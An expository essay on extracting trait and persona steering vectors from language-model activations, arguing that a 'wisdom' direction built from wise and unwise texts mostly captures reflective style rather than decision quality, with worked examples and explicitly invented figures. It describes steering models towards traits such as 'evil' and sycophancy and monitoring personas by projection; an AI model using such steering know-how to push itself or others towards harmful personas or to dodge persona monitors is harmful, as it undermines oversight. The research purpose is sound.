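# Why contrasting wise and unwise text yields a direction for style rather than good judgement

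## How a trait direction is extracted from contrasting text

A trait direction (also called a trait vector, persona vector or steering vector) is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a characteristic, such as politeness or flattery, inside a language model. To get one, they feed the model some texts that show the trait and some that don't, record the model's internal state on each text, average the records for each set and subtract one average from the other. They can use the result to measure how much of the trait a new text shows, or to push the model towards the trait while it writes.

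The same method can be applied to traits other than politeness. One could collect wise and unwise answers and call the difference between them a wisdom direction. But answers that strike people as wise tend to be measured and a bit reflective in style, and the subtraction keeps that style along with whatever good judgement there is.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the process.

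The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to each list, drawing partly on the lists at earlier tokens (the attention step) and partly on each list alone (the feedforward step). Researchers usually call this running total the residual stream, as do Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The model predicts the next token from the final list.

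The activation, written h, is the list of numbers at one token and one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 on which Turner and colleagues ran some of their experiments, it has 1,600 entries. One can treat this list as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 1,600 numbers. Trait extraction assumes that models represent many high-level properties of text along roughly straight lines in this space, so that more polite text lies further along the same line whatever the text is about. This assumption has held often enough that people keep relying on it, but some named traits may have no such line.

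### The difference of means

The standard formula is

v = mean(h on positive texts) − mean(h on negative texts)

where the positive texts show the trait and the negative texts lack it or show its opposite. Take a toy model whose activations have only two entries. If the positive texts average (5, 2) and the negative texts average (1, 2), then v = (4, 0). The piles differ in the first entry, and the second cancels.

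To read a text with v, one projects its activation onto v: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A text with activation (3, 7) scores 12 in the toy model, and a text with activation (0, 7) scores 0, so the first text counts as showing more of the trait. (Some papers divide by the length of v, which only changes the unit. Others use cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the activation as well and so compares angles alone.)

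In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later. They compared each token of the answer with a vector for preferring immediate rewards. The tokens in which the model chose the later cake scored negative, but the words "just a small one now" scored positive even though the model was turning the small cake down. At the level of single tokens, the score matched what the words were about more closely than it matched the model's choice. An average over the whole answer may well still reflect that choice correctly.

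Steering runs the same vector in the other direction, from the researcher into the model. While the model writes, one replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Turner and colleagues took the activations on the single word "Love", subtracted those on "Hate", and added the difference while a model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The continuation without steering was an insult. With steering it became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". There is a ceiling on this. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text, and kept theirs small for that reason.

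In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) give a short proof in favour of subtracting means rather than using a more complex method to compare two sets of activations. Suppose the texts come in pairs, and we want the one vector v that, when added to every negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner in mean squared distance. The best v is the average of the pairwise differences, which equals the difference between the two means, because the mean of a set of points has the smallest mean squared distance to them. But the proof doesn't show that v isolates a trait. If the positive texts are also longer or more formal, v includes the differences in length and formality.

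One common variant, principal component analysis, takes the direction along which the pairwise differences vary most, instead of their average. Another is logistic regression, which *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses. It trains a classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, using two-option questions, and the difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it reached 90%, against 64% for the principal component of the differences and 80% for the classifier. The comparison shows which method steers best towards the positive texts, but no choice of method can ensure that those texts represent the trait.

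### Where the contrasting texts come from

The most obvious source is text that people have written. The smallest case is a pair of words, such as "Love" and "Hate". A researcher might also collect many passages that show the trait and subtract the model's average activation on ordinary text from its average on those passages. For wisdom, this could mean comparing good advice columns with bad ones. Existing texts are easy to collect, but they differ in many ways besides the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which is about steering a model from one word to another, lists several differences that often separate the two sets, including length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. All of these can end up in the vector.

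Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery et al., often cited as Rimsky et al.) uses pairs of nearly identical texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question with two options, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour of interest and the other with the letter for its opposite. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning open to correction by its developers. The researchers record the activation only at the answer letter, take the difference within each pair, and average the differences over many pairs. Because both texts contain the same question, its topic, tone and length cancel out when the activations are subtracted.

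The remaining difference is the letter and what it means in context. The activations for "A" and "B" always form separate clusters because they are different tokens, but about a third of the way up the layers, answers that match the behaviour also separate from answers that don't. Steering along the resulting vectors mostly works. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was an exception. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and slightly lower whether the vector was added or subtracted.

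A multiple-choice format is appealing for wisdom because the answer is a letter, which has no tone of voice, but the activation at that letter could still carry the style of the option it refers to. For example, option A might read like a thoughtful mentor and option B like a reckless teenager.

The third source is the model itself. One can use a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell the model to show the trait while answering some questions, then to show the opposite while answering the same questions. This takes little work and keeps the topics the same in both sets of text, but the model then determines what the trait looks like.

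### The persona-vector pipeline

Chen and colleagues developed the best-known version of this third approach, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises their work. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description, and the rest of the procedure is automatic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applies the procedure to altruism and describes each step, so it is a convenient example.

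1. **Describe the trait.** Their description of altruistic responses begins with an emphasis on "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker".
2. **Write opposed prompts.** Five prefixes ask for altruistic answers and five ask for the reverse.
3. **Write questions that give the trait room to appear.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, produced 50 moral dilemmas about things like charitable giving and helping coworkers.
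4. **Generate answers.** Ten prefixes on 50 questions make 500 combinations.
5. **Filter with a judge.** A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. A pair stays in if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50.
6. **Average.** The researchers run each surviving answer through the model under study (Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers) and average the activations over all the tokens of the answer.
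7. **Subtract.** The mean difference between positive and negative answers gives one vector per layer. Sun and Zhang mostly used the one from layer 20, where the effects were stable.

Other researchers use the same method with different numbers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked for 40 questions per trait in their template. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20, and its judge must also find each answer coherent. *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026) still uses 20 questions with five positive and five negative system prompts, more than a year after Anthropic's summary came out.

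Researchers test a vector by steering a model with it. Anthropic reports that a model steered with the "evil" vector starts to talk about unethical acts, and that one steered with the "sycophancy" vector flatters the user. The vectors are also useful for monitoring, because the projection onto a vector rises before the model begins its answer, which gives some warning of which persona will appear. This is decent evidence that the vectors causally affect something that a judge recognises as the trait.

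How reassuring that is depends on the trait. The worked example in the template of Lu and colleagues is "impolite", with one instruction that asks for harsh answers and another that asks for respectful ones. Impoliteness is a matter of manner, so a judge can score it by reading the answer alone. If the trait is "wise" instead, the model writes what it writes when told to be wise, the judge keeps the answers that sound wise, and nobody checks whether the advice was good. Step 6 further favors style because it gives every token the same weight, and an answer of 200 tokens might state its recommendation in only 15 of them.

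### Register, decision quality and the missing experiment

Register is how a text is written, including its tone, formality, hedging, vocabulary and length, but not what it recommends. "Get the brakes checked before you drive" and "It may be wise, taking the longer view, to have someone look at the brakes before setting out" recommend the same thing in different registers.

Decision quality is how good a recommended choice is, given the information available at the time. A driver who hears the brakes grinding and sets off over a mountain pass has decided badly, even if the car reaches the other side. Advice to make that drive can be written in a style that sounds wise or in one that sounds unwise.

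A direct test of a wisdom direction would use pairs of texts written in the same style, one recommending a better decision than the other. If the direction still distinguished the two, it would be capturing something besides style. Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that extracts a wise-versus-unwise direction, with or without such a test. Wisdom is not among the seven traits that Anthropic lists, which are evil, sycophancy, hallucination, politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) discusses wisdom as a framework for designing AI systems. Most of the evidence relevant to wisdom directions therefore comes from other traits, and applying it to wisdom requires an argument in each case.

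Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits, including *pensive*, *patient* and *strategic*, and the full list may include something closer to wisdom. Their template calls for opposed instructions, however, and has no step that matches style. They also extracted vectors for 275 character roles, including the fool. On one of the main axes along which these role vectors vary in Llama 3.3 70B, the fool is at the same end as the teenager, the comedian, the amateur and the procrastinator. Its position could reflect how the fool talks as easily as how it chooses.

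The closest comparison is a pair of vectors for ethical theories. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting the model to apply one framework raised its score on that framework and lowered its score on the other. Steering with either vector moved both scores together. The two vectors shared most of their direction, and Xu and Sun interpret the shared part as a request to apply *some* framework. Vectors built the same way for optimistic and pessimistic tone shared much less of their direction.

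In that experiment, the method separated two tones better than it separated two ways of judging, which is roughly what a sceptic of wisdom directions would have predicted. But this is only one experiment, and its result may not carry over to wisdom, because Kantians and utilitarians agree about many cases, whereas well-chosen wise and unwise answers to the same question should recommend different things.

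## How wise and foolish example texts come to differ in style

To extract a wisdom direction, a researcher first has to decide which texts are wise. Psychologists have been working in earnest on a definition of wisdom since the 1980s, and most of their definitions describe how a person thinks about a hard problem, with less attention to what the person decides. Texts chosen by these definitions will therefore show a lot of visible thinking, which is largely a matter of wording.

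### What psychologists mean by wisdom

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe the problems that call for wisdom as intractable. These problems involve values that nobody can put on one scale, outcomes that nobody can list in advance, or a situation far outside the person's experience. The person therefore can't calculate the best choice, as they could if they knew all the options and their odds. Johnson and colleagues think wise people handle such problems with strategies at two levels.

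Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself. Many are heuristics, simple rules that need little information, such as "avoid the worst-case scenario". Others are narratives, in which a person uses what they know about causes and similar cases to imagine how things might go. Metacognitive strategies involve thinking about one's own thinking, and people use them to manage the object-level ones. They use them to check whether a rule has the information it needs, choose between conflicting rules, and reject an answer that makes no sense.

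One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" both sound like good rules, but here they conflict. Daphne notices that she doesn't understand the symptoms (intellectual humility) and asks her colleague (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability), then adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference).

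An older and very influential definition comes from the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, describe. They define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. To measure it, they give people a difficult problem that a fictitious person faces, and ask them to think aloud about what that person should consider and do. Trained judges then read the transcripts and rate them on a 7-point scale for each of five criteria:

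- factual knowledge about life, such as how people develop and how relationships work
- procedural knowledge, such as ways to give advice or handle a conflict
- lifespan contextualism, which means taking account of a person's age, family, work and culture
- value relativism, which means acknowledging that people have different values (though without treating all values as equally good)
- recognition and management of uncertainty

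Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it rates highly on all five, for example above 5 on each.

Two published answers, both shortened, respond to a problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. The low-rated answer is about 45 words long, says "No, no way" and calls the marriage a crazy idea. The high-rated answer is about 100 words long and begins "Well, on the surface, this seems like an easy problem". It uses "perhaps" twice and raises the possibility that the girl is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in another culture.

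But the high-rated speaker also grants that marriage at 15 is usually a bad thing, and in the printed version never says what the girl should do. So the two speakers hardly disagree about the marriage. The judges were scoring how much each speaker had considered, and speakers show that in an interview by talking about it. According to *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, at least one study in this tradition even treated the length of a response as a meaningful outcome of wisdom performance.

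In July 2019, a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to look for common ground. Their report, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020), proposes a "common wisdom model" with a metacognitive part and a moral part. *Wisdom in the digital age* summarises the metacognitive part as balancing viewpoints, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and considering several perspectives in a way that fits the context. The moral part, about which the group still had minor disagreements, consists of balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth, and caring about shared humanity (quoted in Journal Entries, *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*).

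Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, argues that the common model describes wise reasoning and may leave out much of what wise behaviour takes, especially empathy and control over one's emotions. She says that after more than twenty years of research she can produce an answer that raters would probably score as wise, but in some family conflicts and useless meetings she yells and slams doors, or would like to. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System* summarises a blunter objection that Monika Ardelt made in 2004, that the Berlin paradigm doesn't measure real wisdom at all.

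Tests of wisdom agree only weakly with one another. *How to measure wisdom* compared the Berlin paradigm with several questionnaires on 170 people, 47 of whom others had nominated as wise. Most correlations between the measures were in the 0.20s, although every measure was related to the nominations. Each test seems to measure a somewhat different part of what people mean by "wise". Two researchers who start from different definitions when extracting a wisdom direction may therefore be looking for different things.

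### What shows in the wording and what shows in the choice

Johnson and colleagues list six metacognitive processes that wise people commonly exhibit. For each process, this table shows what a reader would see in the wording of a piece of advice and what would show only in the choice. The examples are illustrative and don't come from their paper.

| Process | In the wording | In the choice |
|---|---|---|
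| Intellectual humility | "I could be wrong about this" | Leaving a margin in case one is wrong |
| Epistemic deference | "A doctor would know better" | Following the doctor when her advice is unwelcome |
| Scenario flexibility | A list of ways things could go | A plan that is bearable if things go badly |
| Context adaptability | "It depends on your situation" | Advice that changes when the relevant facts change |
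| Perspective seeking | "Your sister may see this differently" | Asking the sister, and changing the plan if she has a point |
| Viewpoint balancing | A sentence for each side | Terms that both sides can accept |

A writer can supply everything in the middle column for any recommendation, even a terrible one, and someone can do everything in the right-hand column and report the result in one plain sentence. The same distinction applies to the moral part of the common model, since anyone can profess goodwill, but the test is who suffers if the advice is wrong. The emotional abilities that Glück wants to add are even harder to find in a text, because we can infer little about how someone would behave during a divorce from a calm paragraph they wrote about one.

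Hedging may be more than noise, since recognising uncertainty is one of the five Berlin criteria. Glück reports a survey in which 30 experts rated how important 47 characteristics are to wisdom, and "recognizing limits of one's own knowledge" scored highest, at 8.8 out of 9 (the ability to give good advice got 8.2). So a direction that responds to the word "perhaps" might be responding to a real component of wisdom, or at least to a sign of one.

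I think the Berlin criterion itself contains the answer to this, because it covers the management of uncertainty as well as its recognition. To manage uncertainty one usually has to do something about it, like getting a second opinion or choosing the option that one can reverse. A text can acknowledge uncertainty in every sentence and then recommend a bet that only makes sense if there isn't any. (Whether hedged wording in fact tends to go with better decisions is an empirical question, which comes up later.)

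In 2000, Baltes and Staudinger had almost no evidence on whether people who do well on the Berlin tasks also manage their own lives well, and they listed this as an open question. They did find that the scores correspond to some extent with a reputation for wisdom. A panel of nonpsychologists who didn't know the Berlin definition nominated 21 of 156 people as wise, and these 21 scored at least as well as clinical psychologists of the same age range. But people may well get such a reputation partly through how they talk, in which case the nominations don't separate manner from judgement either.

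### Good decisions and good outcomes

Sorting advice by how things went for the people who followed it, instead of by its wording, is also unreliable, because results depend partly on luck. For example, the driver with the grinding brakes may still get over the mountain pass.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the outcomes. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that carried a known risk of death. The students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were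 asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Examples collected from life are prone to outcome bias. Baltes and Staudinger expect to find wisdom in biographies, among other places, but people mostly write biographies of those whose choices worked out. Someone who mortgaged the house to start a company usually gets a book only if the company survived, and the book presents them as a visionary. A set of "wise" texts from this source would therefore contain some bad decisions that happened to go well.

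Johnson and colleagues argue that a benchmark for wisdom has to evaluate the process behind an answer as well as the outcome, which seems right, since sorting texts by outcome alone would count lucky gambles as wise. But a reader can see the process in a written text only through its words, so texts sorted by the reasoning they display are sorted mostly by style.

The remaining option is to write down the facts the adviser had and judge the recommendation against them. This is slower, and it works only for cases with enough detail. Glück suspects that we'd need a lot of wisdom to recognise a wise solution to a truly complex problem, so it makes sense to begin with problems simple enough that few people would dispute the answer.

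### How style gets into the collection

Examples of wisdom and foolishness are likely to come from different kinds of writing. Baltes and Staudinger say that philosophy and religious studies have been the main forum for discussing wisdom, and they would also look for it in autobiographies and even state constitutions. Examples of foolishness are more likely to come from comment threads, or from stories about people whose plans went wrong. It seems safe to assume that a philosophical essay is slower, more abstract and more qualified than a comment thread, but this is an argument about genres, and none of the works above measures the difference.

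Proverbs are an exception because they are short and express no doubt, yet Baltes and Staudinger treat them as a store of practical wisdom. In one study, Baltes and a colleague gave adults a life problem and asked them to choose between two proverbs, such as "when there is no wind, grab the oars" and "everything comes to he who waits", which sound much alike but give opposite advice. A researcher who took the wise examples from proverbs and the foolish ones from rambling forum posts would still get a style difference, but the wise texts would be the short, confident ones.

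Few people write foolish advice on purpose, so a researcher who needs examples often has to commission them. The writer then has a few lines in which to make the foolishness recognisable, and the quickest way is to make the adviser sound like a fool, with short sentences and no doubts. Much of the bad advice that costs people money sounds reasonable, but that kind is harder to write, and a reader might not see that it is foolish. This too is an argument without a study behind it. The pattern can also arise without caricature, since the low-rated Berlin answer is short, blunt and certain, and it came from an ordinary participant whom nobody had asked to be foolish.

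Wise decisions stated in plain words tend to get left out of the collection. Suppose a participant in a Berlin interview had said "Get her to wait until she's 18, and find out what's going on at home". That might be excellent advice, but a high score requires high ratings on all five criteria, and two clauses leave no room to display knowledge about culture, values and the course of life. This follows from the scoring rule, so no experiment is needed to show it.

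Much good judgement never becomes text. Someone keeps paying for insurance, or doesn't send an angry email, and writes nothing about it. Glück asks whether a decision based on a gut feeling could count as wise, provided it is morally sound and balances different interests. If it could, some wise decisions involve no explicit reasoning to write down.

The last and easiest way to get example texts is to ask a language model for "wise" and "unwise" answers. The model learned the word "wise" from text that people wrote. Baltes and Staudinger conclude from earlier studies that wisdom has a specific and widely shared meaning in everyday language, and they list being "easily recognized when manifested" among its general properties. So the model has a common picture of wisdom to learn, and that picture probably includes tone of voice, though for wisdom in particular this is again inferred rather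 than shown. A published pair of answers for an "expert" trait, discussed later with steering, does differ mainly in jargon.

The trait description at the start of the persona-vector pipeline can make this worse. A natural description of wisdom, borrowed from the psychologists, would be something like "considers several perspectives and acknowledges the limits of its knowledge". But a model can fully satisfy that description by producing the middle column of the table above. Sun and Zhang's description of altruism at least mentions a cost or risk to the speaker. A description of wisdom could likewise refer to the recommendation, for instance by asking for the option with the best prospects on the stated facts. Each question would then need to include enough facts for the model to work out which option that is.

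Johnson and colleagues worry that when models are trained on their outputs alone, "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". A judge who filters example texts could also approve them for the wrong reasons, such as sounding wise.

### Four answers about a restaurant

Suppose Maria has $9,000 in savings, enough for three months of rent and bills, and nothing else to fall back on. A friend is opening his first restaurant and asks her to invest all of it. She couldn't withdraw the money for at least five years. She asks whether she should invest.

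On these facts, the sound advice is for Maria to keep her savings, because emergency money has to be available at short notice and money put into the restaurant wouldn't be. The restaurant may still be a decent investment for somebody with other reserves. Here are four answers to her question.

| | Sound recommendation | Unsound recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective wording | "It may help to step back and consider what this money is for. A friend's dream matters, and perhaps the restaurant will thrive. Taking the longer view, though, I would lean towards keeping the savings where they are, since you might need them at the very moment the restaurant cannot pay you back." | "It may help to step back and consider what this money is for. Security matters too, and perhaps the restaurant will struggle. Taking the longer view, though, I would lean towards putting the savings into it, since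 you might come to regret the missed chance more than you would regret the lost money." |
| Blunt wording | "No. That's your emergency money. If you lose your job, you can't get it back out of a restaurant. Keep it in the bank." | "Yes. That money's doing nothing in the bank. If the place takes off, you'll kick yourself for sitting it out. Put it all in." |

The two reflective answers have 53 words each. They begin with the same sentence, hedge in the same places and concede something to the other side before giving their advice. The blunt answers have 24 words each and no hedges. Answers in the same row give different advice, which requires different reasons, in almost the same manner, while answers in the same column give the same advice in a different manner.

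Johnson and colleagues' two levels help to explain why the blunt refusal is good advice. At the object level, Maria would keep the money if she followed "avoid the worst-case scenario" and invest it if she followed a rule like "stand by your friends". To choose between these rules, she has to know how long she could live without the $9,000 and how quickly she could get it back. The blunt refusal is based on those two facts, though it shows no deliberation. They are given no weight in the reflective answer in favour of investing, despite all its deliberation. A judge who applied the Berlin criteria would probably still prefer the reflective answer, because it at least mentions more than one side.

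Suppose the restaurant does well and Maria, having invested, doubles her money. The advice to invest was still bad, because nobody could have known this when she asked, and for five years a single expense like a broken boiler could have put her in serious trouble. But a collector who sorts answers by results would label both unsound answers as wise.

In an ordinary collection, a columnist or language model asked for a wise reply to Maria is likely to write the answer at the top left, and one asked for a foolish reply is likely to write the answer at the bottom right. Nobody has asked for the other two. The blunt refusal is what a good friend would say in conversation, and it may turn up on an advice forum, but "wise" isn't the first word a labeller would think of for it. People do make the thoughtful case for handing over the savings, often people who are selling something. But a writer who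 wants to sound foolish won't bother to be thoughtful, and one who wants to sound wise won't give that advice.

In the extreme case, every answer that says to keep the savings is reflective and every answer that says to invest them is blunt. Someone who had only those answers and their labels couldn't tell whether "wise" meant keeping the money or saying "perhaps". A real collection would also include a few blunt answers that say to keep the savings and a few reflective ones that say to invest them.

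## How averaging turns a style difference into the direction

Real collections of wise and unwise answers are less lopsided than the extreme version of Maria's case, but a style difference between them will still survive averaging over hundreds of texts. Averaging removes only the features that are equally common in both sets.

### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose the activation for a text is a sum of four parts:

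h = t + sS + qQ + e

The first part, t, depends on the question the text answers. s is 1 if the wording is reflective and 0 if it is blunt, and S is the change that reflective wording makes to the activation. q is 1 if the recommendation is sound and 0 if it isn't, and Q is the change that a sound recommendation makes to the activation. The last part, e, is the noise, which covers everything else about the text.

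Now average h over the wise texts. The average of s is the share of those texts that are reflective, and the average of q is the share that recommend something sound. The same holds for the unwise texts. If both sets answer the same questions, t cancels in the subtraction, and if the noise averages out, what remains is

v = (difference in reflective share) × S + (difference in sound share) × Q

Each property contributes to the direction v in proportion to how much more common it is among the wise texts, multiplied by the size of its effect on the activation. The label "wise" affects v only by determining which set each text goes into. Reflective wording is a confound, a property that varies with the trait and can be mistaken for it.

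The formula assumes that the effects add up, so that a hedge changes the activation in the same way whatever the text recommends. This is unlikely to hold exactly in real activations, but trait extraction already relies on a similar assumption when it treats a trait as a direction.

### The sums with invented numbers

Nobody has measured S and Q for wisdom, so the following numbers are invented. Let S have length 4 and Q length 1, and let them be perpendicular. Reflective wording appears in 90% of the wise texts and 10% of the unwise ones. Sound decisions appear in 80% of the wise texts and 30% of the unwise ones, so the labels do carry real information about judgement. Then

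style part of v = (0.9 − 0.1) × 4 = 3.2

quality part of v = (0.8 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.5

The length of v is √(3.2² + 0.5²), or about 3.24. Its cosine with the quality direction is 0.5/3.24, or about 0.15. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean a right angle. The quality component accounts for about 2.4% of v's squared length.

If the researcher collects the texts more carefully and reduces the style gap from 80 percentage points to 5, the style part falls to 0.2 while the quality part stays at 0.5. The vector's cosine with quality rises to about 0.93, which looks like a success. The table shows how the four answers to Maria would score under each vector, ignoring noise and the part that depends on the question.

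| Answer to Maria | Score, style gap of 80 points | Score, style gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective, keep the savings | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Reflective, invest them | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Blunt, keep the savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blunt, invest them | 0 | 0 |

Even with a cosine of 0.93, the reflective advice to invest scores higher than the blunt advice to keep the savings, because the size of the style effect counts twice, once when it enters v and again when we project a new text onto v. With these numbers, the blunt advice scores higher only if the style gap falls below about 3 points.

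The result depends heavily on the invented lengths of S and Q. With the original frequencies, the cosine would be 0.53 if S and Q were equally long, and 0.93 if Q were four times as long as S. The argument for expecting a long S depends on how much of a text its style affects, and therefore on how one averages over tokens.

Treating S and Q as perpendicular is also a simplification. If the cosine between them were 0.3, then v (with the 80-point gap) would have a cosine of 0.43 with Q, and about two thirds of its projection onto Q would come from the style part. A moderate cosine with an independent measure of judgement would therefore be weak evidence that v captures judgement.

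### Why more texts don't help

Two kinds of error affect v: sampling noise, which comes from which texts the researcher happened to collect, and bias, which comes from how the researcher chose them. Collecting more texts in the same way reduces the noise but doesn't change the bias.

With 100 texts in each set, the measured style gap would typically be within about 4 points of 80, and the quality gap within about 6 points of 50. With 10,000 texts in each set, both would typically be within a point of those values. The noise term e averages out in the same way, so the cosine with quality gets closer to 0.15 as the sets grow.

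In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how the random part of the difference shrinks as more texts are averaged. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying, with 1,000 stories on each side. They then compared vectors extracted for the same pair from separate sets of stories. With 8 stories per side in each set, the typical cosine between the two vectors was between 0.39 and 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 per side it was above 0.9, and between two halves of the full collection it was above 0.99.

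A biased procedure gives the same biased result on both halves of the data, so close agreement between the halves doesn't show that the direction is right. In the invented example, two large samples would agree almost perfectly on a vector that is 97.6% style by squared length.

Part of each vector depends on which model wrote the stories. Two models each wrote half of them, and vectors from one model's stories had a typical cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. Sampling noise can't explain this, since vectors from separate sets of just 250 stories per side had a cosine of about 0.99. The writer's effect is modest, and each vector still sorted the other model's stories almost perfectly. If both models make wise characters slow and reflective, that habit goes into both sets of vectors, and this comparison can't reveal it.

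How quickly a vector settles may even be misleading. Scherbakov and colleagues could predict it fairly well from word counts alone, because pairs whose two sides used similar words settled more slowly. Truthfulness against lying and egoism against altruism were both among the slowest 5%. A vector from wise and unwise texts in contrasting registers would probably settle quickly because the two sides would use different words, though nobody has tried it.

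### Confounds that researchers arranged on purpose

If the additive model is right, deliberately skewing the data should skew the vector in the same way. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using topic instead of style. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and about 90% of the other came from a single cluster of topics. Their formula differs slightly from the standard one because it subtracts the average over all the concepts instead of the average for an opposite.

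With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so topic supplied about 72% of its squared length. The steering score, which ranges from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers used the topic labels to subtract the topic component, the score returned to 0.583, so the topic component had caused the drop. This is the closest published parallel to the invented example, though it concerns ten concepts, and a topic may be easier to isolate than a register.

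*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a parallel for correctness. It compares two vectors, each an average of correct-minus-wrong differences over 80 pairs of questions. The labels meant the same thing for both vectors, but the two sets of examples differed in how the labels lined up with a second property of the answers. The vectors pointed in different directions when plotted. The paper also checks whether pairs with unusually large differences dominate the average, as a few extremely florid wise texts might. Those pairs do get more weight, but scaling every pair's difference to the same length hardly changed the direction.

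According to the additive model, a property that is equally common on both sides drops out. But *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that, with multiple-choice questions, steering worked better or worse depending on whether A or B stood for the intended answer, even though the extraction data used both letters equally often. The effect might arise during steering, if the model responds differently to the same vector before an A than before a B. Wherever the effect arises, equal frequencies may not be enough to remove a confound in a real model.

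### Averaging over tokens

The persona-vector pipeline weights every token of an answer equally, so style can dominate the average by affecting more tokens. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that in a 200-token answer, reflective wording shifts the activation by 8 units at 100 tokens, and the recommendation shifts it by 20 units at 10 tokens. The recommendation has the larger effect per affected token, but averaged over the whole answer, style contributes 100 × 8/200 = 4 units and the recommendation contributes 10 × 20/200 = 1. These are the lengths of S and Q used above.

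In a language model, attention copies information forward from earlier tokens. For example, the tokens after "keep it in the bank" can carry information about that advice. This calculation ignores that and treats each token's activation as if it reflected only that token. Scherbakov and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-8B using 3.3 million story tokens. In the early layers, a token's projection onto a concept vector depended mostly on the word at that position. By layer 22 of 36, it depended much more on the preceding words (a correlation of 0.44). Punctuation marks gave the clearest readings, ahead of content words. A full stop expresses no style or opinion by itself, so its activation must summarise the earlier text.

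How much this helps depends on where the recommendation appears in the answer. In the blunt answers to Maria it is the first word, so the activations at every later token can carry it. In the reflective answers it comes more than 30 words into an answer of 53, and until then the activations can reflect it only to the extent that the model anticipates it. The correlation between a token's projection and the words that come later is 0.14, which suggests some anticipation but not much. Attention also copies style forward as well as decisions, and nobody seems to have measured which it copies more.

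Other evidence suggests that these vectors contain more than typical vocabulary. For ten of their pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns like "thing" and "place", then extracted the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. The lowest, for a pair about pushing utilitarian views, was 0.78. So removing "perhaps" and "perspective" probably wouldn't change a wisdom vector much. But register also includes sentence length, syntax and the order in which a writer raises points, and replacing 60 words leaves most of that unchanged.

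### Other ways to compute the direction

Because averaging causes the problem, one might instead try logistic regression, or principal component analysis of either the pairwise differences or the activations. The table shows the result of applying each method to the invented example with the 80-point style gap, assuming that wording and soundness are unrelated within each set and ignoring noise and differences between questions.

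| Method | Cosine with quality |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.15 |
| First principal component of all activations | 0.10 |
| First principal component of the pairwise differences | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 |

The principal components do worse than the average because they capture whatever varies most, which here is style. In a real collection, topic or length could vary most instead.

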